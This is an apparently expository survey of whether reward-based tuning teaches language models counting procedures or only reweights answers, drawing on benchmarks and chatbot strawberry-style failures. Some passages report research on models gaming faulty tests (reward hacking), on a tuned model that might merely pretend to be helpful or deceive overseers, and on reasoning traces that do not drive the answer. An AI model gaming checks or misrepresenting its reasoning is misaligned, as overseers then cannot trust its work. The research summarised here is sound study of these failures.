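A prompt changes what a language model writes without changing its weights. If a question follows the heading "Spelling exercise, with working", the model predicts the kind of text that usually comes after such a heading. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, ask whether RLHF does much the same thing. Under their RLHF conditioning hypothesis, the tuned model is still the pretrained predictor, but it now predicts text given that the text meets some standard, such as being helpful. Unlike a prompt, which has to supply the exact words that come first, a reward can impose a condition that is hard to put into words.

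Korbak and colleagues' account of the KL penalty as Bayesian updating supports this view. Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain", and say that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if Korbak and colleagues' result holds in practice.

The alternative is that RLHF trains something like an agent whose actions are words. Such a model steers the text towards whatever scores well, even if a person would be unlikely to write it. A conditioned predictor should keep equally good answers in their old proportions, but an agent could score just as well by always giving one of them. Tuned models often settle on a narrow range of answers, which is some evidence against the conditioning hypothesis, although imperfect training could also narrow a predictor's answers.

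Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which a predictor could become an agent. One starts from the internal machinery that a pretrained model needs for working out how to reach a goal, since it has to predict what people with goals will write. Training for helpfulness might first make the model predict a helpful assistant and then strip away everything except that machinery, because modelling the rest of the assistant earns no reward. A KL penalty or some continued pretraining should help prevent this, because the model then has to remain good at predicting text in general. The other is that an agent may be simpler to store. A predictor's weights have to store the condition that specifies what to predict, and a complicated condition may take more storage than a simple goal plus a general ability to work out what the raters want.

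The distinction between predictor and agent matters to Hubinger and colleagues for safety, since an agent might deceive its overseers, but it matters less for counting. A predictor conditioned on the count being correct might actually count, because text that gives the right count for a thirty-letter string most probably comes from a writer who went through the letters. The predictor could do this only if the pretrained model could already simulate such a writer. An agent might keep guessing if guesses scored well enough.

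They also argue that a reward does not determine which condition the model ends up with, a point that applies more directly to counting. Training for helpfulness could produce the text of a helpful AI or of one pretending to be helpful, because both would score well. Similarly, rewards for correct letter counts in familiar words fit both "the writer counts the letters" and "the writer gives the number that people usually give for this word". The two conditions lead to different answers only when the usual number is wrong or does not exist, as with misspellings and random strings.

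### What a reward strengthens

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* mainly argues that systems trained with rewards need not come to want reward. It also gives an account of what each update does to a network. The first version said that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this claim as not true in general and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations and so "chisels cognitive grooves" into the system.

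The essay adds that training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. The same holds for counting questions in which the plausible number is always the right one. Identical questions and rewards can then strengthen guessing in a model that begins by guessing, and counting in a model that begins by spelling words out.

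Azarbal and co-workers tested part of this idea in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a faulty test, along with a prompt that encouraged it to cheat by writing code just to pass the tests. They kept only the 146 solutions that did not cheat and used them as training examples, with the encouraging prompt removed. GPT-4o still cheated more after training on them. Half of the examples mentioned a test case in their written reasoning, and about a third stated an intention to pass the tests, which probably explains much of the effect. GPT-4.1, which cheated often to begin with, did so less after the same training. The method was supervised fine-tuning on selected answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference tuning.

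In the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, one reader separated two claims. The first is that rewarding an answer makes the written reasoning that led to it more likely, which the experiment supports. The second, which is closer to Turner's original claim, is that training strengthens the internal computation that produced the words. This is less certain, because each update changes the weights in whatever way most easily makes the same tokens more probable, and that could involve a different computation. So rewarding written counts should make them more common, but it may not strengthen the process that made the earlier ones accurate.

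### The objection that the contrast is false

Suppose a model gives the right count for every string anyone could enter. Its outputs then exactly match those of a counting procedure, and saying that it "merely" gives right numbers a high probability seems to add nothing. The same description fits an ordinary counting program, which gives the right number a probability of one. On this view, reshaping a distribution far enough is the same as teaching a procedure.

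The mathematics gives the objection some support. Li and Liu solve the formula for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO. Any distribution of answers is therefore optimal under some reward, as long as the reference model gives each of those answers some probability. In the strawberry example with β at 0.5, a developer might want the model to spell the word out 95 per cent of the time, say "3" directly 4 per cent and say "2" directly 1 per cent. The reward for the spelled-out count would then have to be about 2.4 points higher than for the bare "3" and 3.6 points higher than for "2". Li and Liu show that even supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, which can clearly teach, fits this form. The claim that training reweights the reference model's answers therefore rules out almost nothing unless it comes with a limit on how far the probabilities can move.

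The objection also holds in the extreme case. No model could memorise the answers for all strings of twenty letters, so one that gets them all right must compute them somehow.

Training rewards answers to a finite list of questions, and different rules can give the same answers to all of them. One rule is to count the letters. Another is to count them in words of up to ten letters and answer 2 for any longer word. If the training words have at most ten letters, both rules earn the same rewards. Which rule the model learns depends on the network, its pretraining and the training algorithm. So even thoroughly reshaping the answers to the training questions does not by itself teach a procedure.

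Researchers can test for this difference by asking a model to count a given letter in random strings. If it makes no mistakes on 3,000 strings of twenty letters, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about one such string in a thousand. But about 96 per cent of these strings contain the letter at most twice, so a model could score well without being able to count to five. They would therefore also need strings with many copies of the letter. Testing twenty-letter strings would not cover forty-letter ones. For those, researchers can run another test or look at how the model reaches its answers, because knowing the steps makes it possible to predict where they will fail.

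### Tokens, written solutions and computations

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "reweighting" for different effects of training. It can mean a change in the probability of single tokens, in the probability of whole written solutions, or in how much the network relies on each of its internal computations.

Suppose a base model counts through a thirty-letter string, using one token per letter. At each step it gives the right token a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.5. It will complete a correct count about once in a trillion attempts. Tuning then raises the 0.4 to 0.99, and the model gets 74 per cent of the counts right. Tuning has only made common tokens more common, but the model now regularly produces full solutions that nobody could have found by sampling the base model. Comparisons of token probabilities before and after tuning therefore cannot show on their own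 that a model gained no new solutions.

Li and Liu make a similar distinction. In what they call tail reweighting, training makes complete solutions common when they already appear in large samples from the base model. Crossing a barrier means succeeding where success requires a run of unlikely intermediate steps. In their view, rewards alone do not achieve this, and training also needs something that preserves partial progress, such as search, rewards for steps or outside tools.

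Training a model to write better steps does not always improve its solutions. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares rewards for steps with rewards for final answers in a half-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics. When rewarded only for steps, the model often wrote reasoning that contradicted itself even though each step looked plausible.

A model's written solution also may not reflect the computation that produces its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem, with rewards based only on the final answer. To test whether the model used its written reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at each token in turn, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability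 after the full reasoning. If the answer was just as probable after the first few words, the rest of the reasoning had little effect on it.

RLVR improved accuracy, but on 19 of the 40 tasks the written reasoning had less influence on the answer after training than before. On 18 tasks the reasoning ended up with almost no influence. In one matrix-manipulation task, the written steps shrank to vague plans while accuracy rose. Where the reasoning had little influence and was too vague for another model to recover the answer from it, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The influence of the reasoning rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On many of these tasks, then, training strengthened correct answers without strengthening the written method. The model may still have used some internal procedure, which this test cannot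 detect.

A model trained with rewards for correct answers can still learn to rely on its written steps. Yu and colleagues found that a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on good reasoning before RLVR had this effect. Adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer also worked, without reducing accuracy.

A tuned model can also write a new kind of solution using a computation it already had. For example, a base model might keep a running total when it numbers the items in a list but never do so with letters. If tuning connects that ability to questions about letters, the model will start to write correct letter counts that were absent from even very large samples of its earlier answers. The computation that keeps the total would be the same as before, but the model would now use it for letters too. Sampling the base model's answers to letter questions would suggest that tuning had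 created the skill. Researchers would have to examine the network, or test the base model on lists, to find out that most of the skill was already there.

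## Tests of counting and arithmetic in released models

Researchers have tested more than two hundred released models by varying the length of the input, the symbols to be counted and the plausibility of the right answer. Most of the models had already had some form of tuning, so the tests show more about what a finished model does than about at what stage of training it learned to do it.

### Letter counting in 2024

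In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 randomly chosen words. The prompt gave the correct counts for "strawberry" as an example. A model failed on a word if it miscounted any of the letters. GPT-4o did best, failing on 17 per cent of the words, while most of the models failed on more than half.

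A model that had memorised the answers for familiar words should do better on common words than on rare ones. Fu and colleagues found almost no such relation. The correlations between word frequency and errors ranged from −0.05 to 0.02. Errors depended much more on whether letters repeated. The models rarely reported letters that were not in the word and were usually right about letters that occurred once, but they did far worse on letters that occurred twice or more. Most of their wrong answers for those letters were too low.

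One explanation Fu and colleagues suggest is that models tend to answer 0 or 1 because most letters occur in a word once or not at all. A model that answered 1 whenever a letter was present would get every letter of "carrot" right except the r, without counting anything. But a model that counted and sometimes missed the second r would make the same mistake, so the pattern fits both explanations.

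In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) asked models to count one letter at a time in 500 words. GPT-4o was right 82 per cent of the time, and eight open models scored between 27 and 61 per cent. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before it answered, its accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Models specialised in programming did no better than general ones when they answered in ordinary language, but the Python code they wrote on request solved the tasks. Some 2024 models could therefore already count by a reliable method, but often did not use it until asked. Prompting elicited the method without further training.

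### Counting repeated symbols until the model fails

Counting letters in words is a limited test because words are short and rarely contain the same letter more than three times. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) reports results for a test without this limit, called Stable Counting Capacity. Dai and Fan gave 126 model variants strings such as "a, a, a, a", asked for the number of items as a single integer, and allowed no tools.

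Dai and Fan used an adaptive ladder to find each model's limit. The program starts with a target length of 32 items, draws 16 random lengths within 20 per cent of it (26 to 38), and asks the model to count a string of each length. If the average error is below 5 per cent of the target, the program moves on to longer strings. After a failure, it tries a target between the longest pass and the shortest failure, and keeps narrowing the gap. Because the lengths vary within each round, a model cannot pass by repeating one number, and Dai and Fan put the chance of passing by guesswork at about 0.025 per cent. Passing does not require exact counts, however, and at a target of 400 a model could be wrong by 19 items on average and still pass.

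Every model could count correctly only up to a limit far below the length of text it could accept as input, and failed suddenly beyond it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave correct counts throughout its stable range and then jumped to numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far from them. Across all the models, 500 was the most common wrong answer. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, made its first error at 27 items and soon answered 60, and later 100, for strings of many different lengths. About 5 per cent of all replies contained no valid single number. Some were blank, and others repeated the prompt or added stray formatting.

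Later in the year, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) replaced these results with a larger set from a stricter test. Dai and Fan now tested each length in turn, starting from a single item, and accepted only exact answers. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length at which exact answers stop being the majority, so a single mistake no longer decides the result. By this measure, Gemma 3 27B has a capacity of 36 items. The median across 205 models was 50, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on.

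In the models that Dai and Fan scanned repeatedly, accuracy typically fell from 80 to 20 per cent over a stretch about a tenth as long as the model's capacity. Occasional slips would produce a much more gradual fall. Suppose a model had the same small chance of losing count at every item and never recovered. With a capacity of 50, it would still be 80 per cent accurate at 16 items and would not drop to 20 per cent until 116. That fall would take about 100 items, compared with about five at the typical steepness.

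The May paper concluded that models rely on a limited number of internal states, much as a person counts on fingers, and guess when these run out. This limit does not by itself rule out a procedure. Someone counting on ten fingers repeats the same step for each object rather than picking a plausible number, even though the method fails at eleven.

Some of the later errors also look too regular to be guesses. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors. It made the same mistake when it had to write the number in words, so writing digits was not the cause. When Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit of the count, the model was right for 233 of 240 strings with up to 479 items. A model that had fallen back on round numbers could not do this. Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before it answers, so it may have counted in groups and missed one block of a hundred. Exact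 accuracy can therefore fall sharply while most of a procedure still works. In other cases, the wrong answers clustered at round numbers whatever the true count, as they had in May.

Newer models are only slightly better at this test. The median capacity was 35 for models released in 2023, of which there were only four, and 56 for those released in 2026, while the median length of text that models accept grew about eightyfold. Some newer versions did much worse than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 could count to about 620, but Opus 4.7 only to about 157. Such a drop could come from changes in pretraining, tuning or design, which these measurements cannot distinguish.

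### Changing the symbol or separator

Dai and Fan also measured the capacities of 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and separator. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | "a" with commas | "β" with commas | "a" with spaces | "a" with § signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 370 | 96 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 318 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 189 | 198 | 125 | 31 |
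| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 89 | 89 | 42 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 28 | 11 | 17 |

Two scans of the same model can differ by 20 to 30 per cent, so small differences in the table mean little. The large ones are hard to reconcile with a general counting procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 loses almost nine-tenths of its capacity when the items are separated by section signs instead of commas, so whatever method it uses with commas does not carry over well. Gemini 3.7 Flash has no measurable loss with section signs.

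Across all 16 models, the model explained 77 per cent of the variation in capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the format (symbol and separator) explained only 6 per cent. Models that count far in one format therefore tend to count far in the others. These shares depend on how much the models differ. Among six open models with similar capacities, the model explained 39 per cent and the format 30 per cent.

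Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the standard comma-separated string exactly, to check whether models can keep track of the symbols at all. Claude Sonnet 5 copied strings of up to 448 items but could count only up to 89, so it loses count of strings it can still reproduce. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 items and counted up to 352. The copying test did not include section signs, so its results don't show why those signs cause so much trouble.

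### Different wrong guesses on identical lists

Strings of identical symbols are unusual text, so a model might do better with ordinary lists. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven tuned open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked for the number of items in each as a single integer. Several models gave wrong answers for more than half of the lists made up of common English words.

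The mistakes differed from model to model. Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of 10 common words correctly but got only 5 per cent of the lists of 11 right, and its usual wrong answer was 12. Gemma 2 27B also tended to replace odd counts with a nearby even number. Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were almost always too low, and OLMo 2 32B's errors clustered on a few numbers such as 8, 9 and 11. The pattern can also differ within a model family, since the smaller Gemma 2 9B did not favour even numbers.

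When a model gets all the lists of 10 words right and nearly all the lists of 11 wrong, a strong bias towards certain answers explains the result better than slips in counting, because one more word makes the task only slightly harder. The bias must come partly from the model, since every model saw the same lists. The odd-even pattern persisted in the three models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested with reworded questions. It also persisted when they asked how many arguments the model would pass to a software tool, which is closer to practical use.

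Measurements inside the models usually recovered the correct count even when the answer was wrong, so the models may compute a count and then output a different number. If so, they have part of the procedure, but their answers do not reliably depend on it.

### What written steps add

Most of the list errors disappeared when models were told to write out the items before giving the total. With this instruction, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B were right 98 to 100 per cent of the time. OLMo 2 32B improved from very low accuracy to 100 per cent on even counts and 97 per cent on odd ones.

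Written reasoning helped much less with strings of identical symbols. In May, Dai and Fan found that reasoning versions of models used several times as many tokens for small gains or even losses. Their later study tested 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. But some models gained a lot. Several DeepSeek models could count only 10 to 15 items directly but at least 70 with reasoning, when Dai and Fan allowed them long enough responses.

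Dai and Fan's proposed explanation would also account for the success with lists. A model counting the items on a shopping list can write "apple, 1" and "banana, 2", and each note refers to a recognisable place in the input. In a row of identical letters, nothing distinguishes the 37th from the 38th, so the model cannot use its notes to find its place again.

Dai and Fan also read 697 pieces of reasoning that had led to wrong counts. In 434 of them, the final number did not follow from the visible steps. Some models copied the string into their reasoning and counted the copy, but the copy often ran too long or stopped at a round total. Even correct answers did not always come from the written count. One model abandoned its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. Some companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the missing steps may sometimes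 exist but be hidden. Still, these cases resemble the finding by Yu and colleagues that written reasoning can have little influence on the answer.

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) looked more closely at how reasoning changes the way models use their input. They showed seven open models one letter per turn in a conversation, then asked which of two letters had appeared more often. In the standard version, each model saw 40 letters, for example 22 of one and 18 of the other. Given the same conversation, the model answered either directly or after reasoning in writing.

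Xue and colleagues then estimated how much the letter at each position moved the model's preference between the two answers. If a model counts correctly, every position has the same weight, because each letter adds one to its total. In direct answers, the last few letters had by far the most weight and those in the middle had very little. The models also gave the correct answer a probability close to 50%. With reasoning, the weights became nearly equal and the answers improved.

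This is better evidence of a procedure than a rise in accuracy alone, since a model could become more accurate by making slightly better use of recent letters. In the reasoning that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back through the letters, wrote down intermediate counts and used them for the final answer. Xue and colleagues did not alter those counts to see whether the answer changes, so they have not established that it depends on them. The method is also inefficient, because the models recount everything each time and longer sequences take more reasoning.

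The same study tested whether feedback could improve direct answers. The models played ten rounds in one conversation and were told after each decision only whether it was right. Over the ten rounds they became more confident, gave the correct answer a lower probability and relied even more on the last letter. The feedback was only text in the conversation and did not change the models' weights, so this result is weak evidence about what training on the same signal would achieve.

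### Arithmetic and common answers

Arithmetic problems can also get longer and less familiar while the rules stay the same. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an early test of length, found that GPT-4 got only 59 per cent of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and that its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew longer. Multiplying longer numbers takes more steps, so occasional slips would cause some of this decline even if the model knew the procedure.

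*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead varied how probable the right answer was. One task was to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the decoded text was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. The steps are the same in both cases, so a model that simply carried them out would do equally well on both. The same researchers later tested o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did much better overall, but it was still more accurate and used fewer reasoning tokens when the answer was probable.

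More recent models can carry out long sums if they write down the steps. As a check on their counting results, Dai and Fan gave three reasoning models a starting number and a list of amounts to add or subtract, again without tools. Claude Sonnet 5 remained 100 per cent accurate up to 320 changes, the longest list in the test, and GPT-5.6 Terra was 95 per cent accurate over the same range. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached its limit at 276. The lists test how many steps a model can carry out, not how many digits it can handle. Sonnet 5 kept a running total through 320 additions and subtractions but lost count of a row of identical letters after 89, so its trouble with the letters is unlikely to come from an inability to add one repeatedly. In the sums, each amount has its own line, so the model can find its place again.

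Counting tests give mixed support to the idea that models favour common answers. Ait Hou and colleagues relate the wrong numbers that models favoured in their study to the bias described in *Embers of Autoregression*. They counted how often different integers occur in 50,000 documents from OLMo's training data, and found that OLMo was more accurate when the right answer was a common integer, with a correlation of 0.66. But small integers are both common and easy to count to, which could produce the correlation on its own. For lists of eight or more items, the correlation disappeared (−0.12). Frequency in text therefore does not explain which wrong answers OLMo prefers on the longer lists.

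### Tokenization, architecture and the missing comparison

Preference tuning could cause these failures, since a reward for plausible answers could teach a model to guess. But the same errors might arise without any tuning, from how the text is encoded as input or from the network's design.

Errors in letter counting are usually blamed on tokenization. Fu and colleagues tested this with letters that occur twice in a word. The models failed about equally often whether the two copies were in the same token or in different ones, although separate tokens should have made the copies easier to tell apart. Xu and Ma gave the open models each letter of the word as a separate token, which did not help either. Models rarely see words in that form, so unfamiliarity could have cancelled out the benefit, but the same models lost only a little accuracy when they judged whether film reviews were positive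 from letter-by-letter input.

Tasks that don't require looking inside words give similar results. Ait Hou and colleagues included lists of random strings, which took about four times as many tokens per item as common words. All seven models counted the random strings more accurately. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, scored 70 per cent on common words and 92 per cent on random strings. Random strings are also easier to tell apart than everyday words, which may explain part of the difference, but the result rules out the simple view that more tokens make counting harder. In Dai and Fan's test with different symbols and separators, the number of tokens per item explained only about 1 per cent of the variation within models. Tokenization may well make letter counting harder, but it cannot account for most of these failures.

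The case for architecture is stronger. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, processes its input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A recurrent network, an older type, reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, so it can add one at each step for as long as the input lasts. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2025) trained small networks of both types from scratch to count, then tested them on sequences longer than any in training.

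Chang and Bisk started some of the training counts at a higher number, so that the networks learned that 51 follows 50 without ever seeing 51 items. Otherwise, the networks could not be expected to produce numbers that were absent from their training. All the transformers counted perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. On longer sequences, results depended on the positional embedding, which encodes each token's position. With four layers, the best of five training runs reached 99 per cent with rotary embeddings and between 46 and 84 per cent with the other four options. When the task was to count in cycles of ten, the rotary version failed even at the training lengths, while two of the others were perfect on longer sequences. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, succeeded at every version of the task.

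Chang and Bisk trained transformers without human preferences or a reward for plausible answers, and most still failed to extend what they had learned, so preference tuning is not needed to produce this kind of failure. Their networks had at most four layers and learned only to count, so the exact limits may not apply to large language models. Xue and colleagues leave open whether pretraining, later training or architecture causes the uneven weights they found in direct answers.

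Ait Hou and colleagues also tested a few of their models before and after tuning. On common words, the base version of Qwen 2.5 32B already scored 47 percentage points higher on even counts than on odd ones, and the gap was 77 points in the tuned version. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gap grew from 22 to 53 points. The models had the bias before tuning, and tuning made it stronger. Since the comparison covers all the tuning at once, it cannot separate the effect of preference tuning from that of training on example answers.

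OLMo 2 can be studied in more detail because its developers released versions from several stages of training. When the base model was wrong, it tended to choose small numbers such as 4, 5 or 6, and one mid-sized number made up only 7 per cent of its wrong answers. That share rose to 17 per cent after DPO and 28 per cent in the final model. Ait Hou and colleagues found no sign in the preference data that the preferred answers contained this number unusually often. They could not measure the share after supervised fine-tuning alone, because that version almost never replied with a number. The rise from 7 to 17 per cent could therefore have come from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, the preference pairs or both.

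## Counting errors in public chatbots and how they were fixed

When a chatbot's mistake becomes famous, its developers have a reason to fix it, and users then try similar questions. If the fix gave the model a counting procedure, the model should also answer correctly for words that nobody had complained about. Most of the evidence is screenshots and news stories, but in a few cases someone repeated a question enough times to measure a model's failure rate.

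### From strawberry to blueberry

In August 2024, people began sharing screenshots of chatbots that counted two r's in "strawberry". Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) collected several, including one in which ChatGPT insisted on two even after the user had spelled out the word and counted three. One reader who tried it found that the chatbot was right about "raspberry" and "loganberry". Another got several draft answers from Google's Gemini, one of them correct, but on a second try every draft was wrong. A model that gives both "2" and "3" a substantial probability would behave like this.

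The error can arise without preference tuning. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, trained a small model only to predict text from a 2023 collection. It completed a sentence about the number of r's in "strawberry" with 2. A second model, trained on the same text but with each token's spelling built into its input, answered 3. One prompt is weak evidence, but on 2,450 questions about other words and letters, the added spelling raised accuracy from 12.6 to 27.4 per cent. The second model still got most answers wrong, so a model can have the letters available and still fail to count them.

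OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and users soon found that it counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. One user typed the word in several formats, which changes how it splits into tokens, and got three each time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that the router, which sends each question to either a reasoning model or a faster one, was broken during these tests. Some users may therefore have reached a weaker model than OpenAI intended.

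A blogger then wrote a script that asked ten models the same question many times, with no other instructions. For "strawberry", nine of the ten, including GPT-5 Chat, the version without reasoning, were right in all 100 trials. In 274 trials with "blueberry", most models were again right every time, but GPT-5 Chat often answered 3. The script requested GPT-5 Chat by name, so a faulty router cannot explain its errors.

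A model that gets 100 out of 100 right probably has an error rate below 3 per cent, so chance does not explain the difference between the two words. Difficulty does not explain it either, since "blueberry" is shorter and has fewer copies of the letter being counted. GPT-5 Chat evidently did not use the same reliable procedure for both questions. It may have learned to answer 3 to questions about letters in berries, which would make it right about one word and wrong about the other, but nobody has tested this explanation.

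Some of the wrong replies showed steps that the model had apparently fitted to its answer. One listed the letters as "b, b, b", and another misspelled the word as "blueberrby", which added a third b. In other replies, the model began with 3, went through the letters and changed its answer to 2. GPT-5 Chat could therefore count the letters at least some of the time, but it tended to give a number before counting.

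### Strawberry right, cranberry wrong

On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that the chatbot could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple 'how many "r"s...'* (2026) reports that one user then posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT found one r in "cranberry", which has three. TechRadar's reporter tried the same word with GPT-5.5 and got 2, although "strawberry" still produced the correct 3.

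The two people may have used different models. Goldman (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying subscribers on 23 April. GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as the default only on 5 May, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026). The same model could also have given both answers, because each reply is a random sample.

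TechRadar's reporter suggested that OpenAI had hard-coded the solution for particular words. The pattern fits a narrow shift in the answer to one question. It differs from the blueberry case, because a general drift towards answering 3 for berries would have made the answer for "cranberry" right. But OpenAI has not said what it changed. It could have added training examples, put a line in the system prompt (the hidden instructions that come before a conversation) or done something else. It is also unclear whether there was a recent fix, since GPT-5 Chat had already answered the strawberry question correctly 100 times out of 100 eight months earlier.

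The cranberry screenshots are also weak evidence of how often ChatGPT failed. If it were right 98 per cent of the time and a thousand people tried it, about 20 would see a wrong answer, and they would have more reason to post their results than the others. The reporter's own attempt is less selective, but it is only one trial. To show that a repair covered one word and missed others, someone would need to choose a list of words in advance and ask the model versions from before and after the change about each word many times.

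Researchers at Google DeepMind have since measured this kind of inconsistency on easy questions in general. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions arranged in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of individual answers right, but only 80.5 to 92.4 per cent of families when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

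So even the best current models sometimes get an easy question right and a near-copy wrong. But Kelly and colleagues chose their questions partly because models had failed on them, much as people share chatbot errors on social media. Each family of similar questions started from one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and reviewers had to agree that a failure would look absurd. The scores therefore probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary easy questions. They also combine 20 kinds of task, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved interpreting images, so they don't measure letter counting specifically.

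### Evidence of training on the question itself

Rabe and colleagues tried small variations on the strawberry question in November 2025. They say that the most advanced models could by then answer the original correctly, but that it took only a few attempts to find variants the models got wrong. Their screenshots show errors by ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini failed when the question included an extra r in "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis. Other examples use misspelled or made-up words. The researchers designed the variants to trip the models up, so the examples show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

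A second set of screenshots, from January 2026, is meant to show that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. This is plausible, because the question had embarrassed developers and adding a few examples to the training data would be easy. But a model's replies are only indirect evidence of what was in its training data. The question had also been a popular joke since 2024, so the web pages used to pretrain newer base models could have included the right answer many times. A user could not tell whether a model had memorised the answer during pretraining or preference tuning.

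Either kind of memorisation could be narrow. Rabe and colleagues list 16 ways of writing "strawberry", with different capitals, spaces and punctuation, for which GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens. A person who can count r's would hardly notice the difference between "strawberry" and "STRAWBERRY", but a model has to learn that all these token sequences spell the same word, and it may not apply an answer learned for one sequence to another.

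### Instructions to number the letters

Anthropic took a more general approach with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. In the system prompt, it told Claude to think step by step and number each word, letter or character before answering whenever someone asked for a count. Willison (2025) notes in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that Anthropic publishes most of the system prompts for its chat models, and that they can often be read as lists of things earlier models did wrong.

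The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so the probability of an immediate "3" is the same as before. But the model no longer answers immediately, because it first has to write "s, 1", "t, 2" and so on. The developers have supplied the procedure in words, so the model only needs to spell the word and keep track of the numbers. Because the instruction doesn't name a particular word, it should help with "cranberry" as much as with "strawberry".

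The Claude 4 models followed in May 2025, and their system prompt no longer contained the instruction. In *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities*, Breunig (2025) asked Claude 4 about "strawberry" and got a correct answer. He concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly moved the fix into post-training, through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has not confirmed this, and a correct answer to the most famous counting question is poor evidence for it.

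The blueberry trials are better evidence that the models themselves had acquired the habit. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 received only the question, with no system prompt, and in the published replies both split "blueberry" into letters before answering 2. Sonnet 4 numbered all nine letters and marked each as a b or not. If post-training produced this habit, it did more than make one number more likely, because the model applied written steps to a word that was not yet a famous example. Claude 3.7 could already follow such steps when told to, so this looks more like eliciting an existing skill than teaching a new one. It is not known whether Anthropic used example answers, preferences or automatic checks.

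### Reasoning modes and routing

A reasoning mode makes the model write intermediate steps before every answer, without an instruction to count. It is separate from the model's distribution of direct answers, but it is still a product of training, since developers usually build it with reinforcement learning on checked answers. It also doesn't specify which steps the model writes. In the blueberry trials, gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open reasoning models, wrote "Likely answer: 1" in its reasoning and gave that wrong number without counting.

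Even when a reasoning model does count, the familiar spelling can interfere. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) reproduces the reasoning of a model asked about "strawberrry", with three r's in a row. The model first spelled the word the normal way, then numbered all eleven letters and correctly found r's at positions 3, 8, 9 and 10. It then questioned the total of four several times and considered whether the user had meant "strawberry".

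Systematic tests of character tasks also give mixed results for reasoning. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on tasks that included counting the characters in a word. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7 per cent for English words that form a single token to 46.2 per cent for those split into six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100 to 75 per cent. Some models appear in only one of the two groups, so the difference is not purely an effect of reasoning. In one model, Qwen3.6-27B, switching reasoning on lowered accuracy at recognising palindromes from 95.2 to 88.6 per cent.

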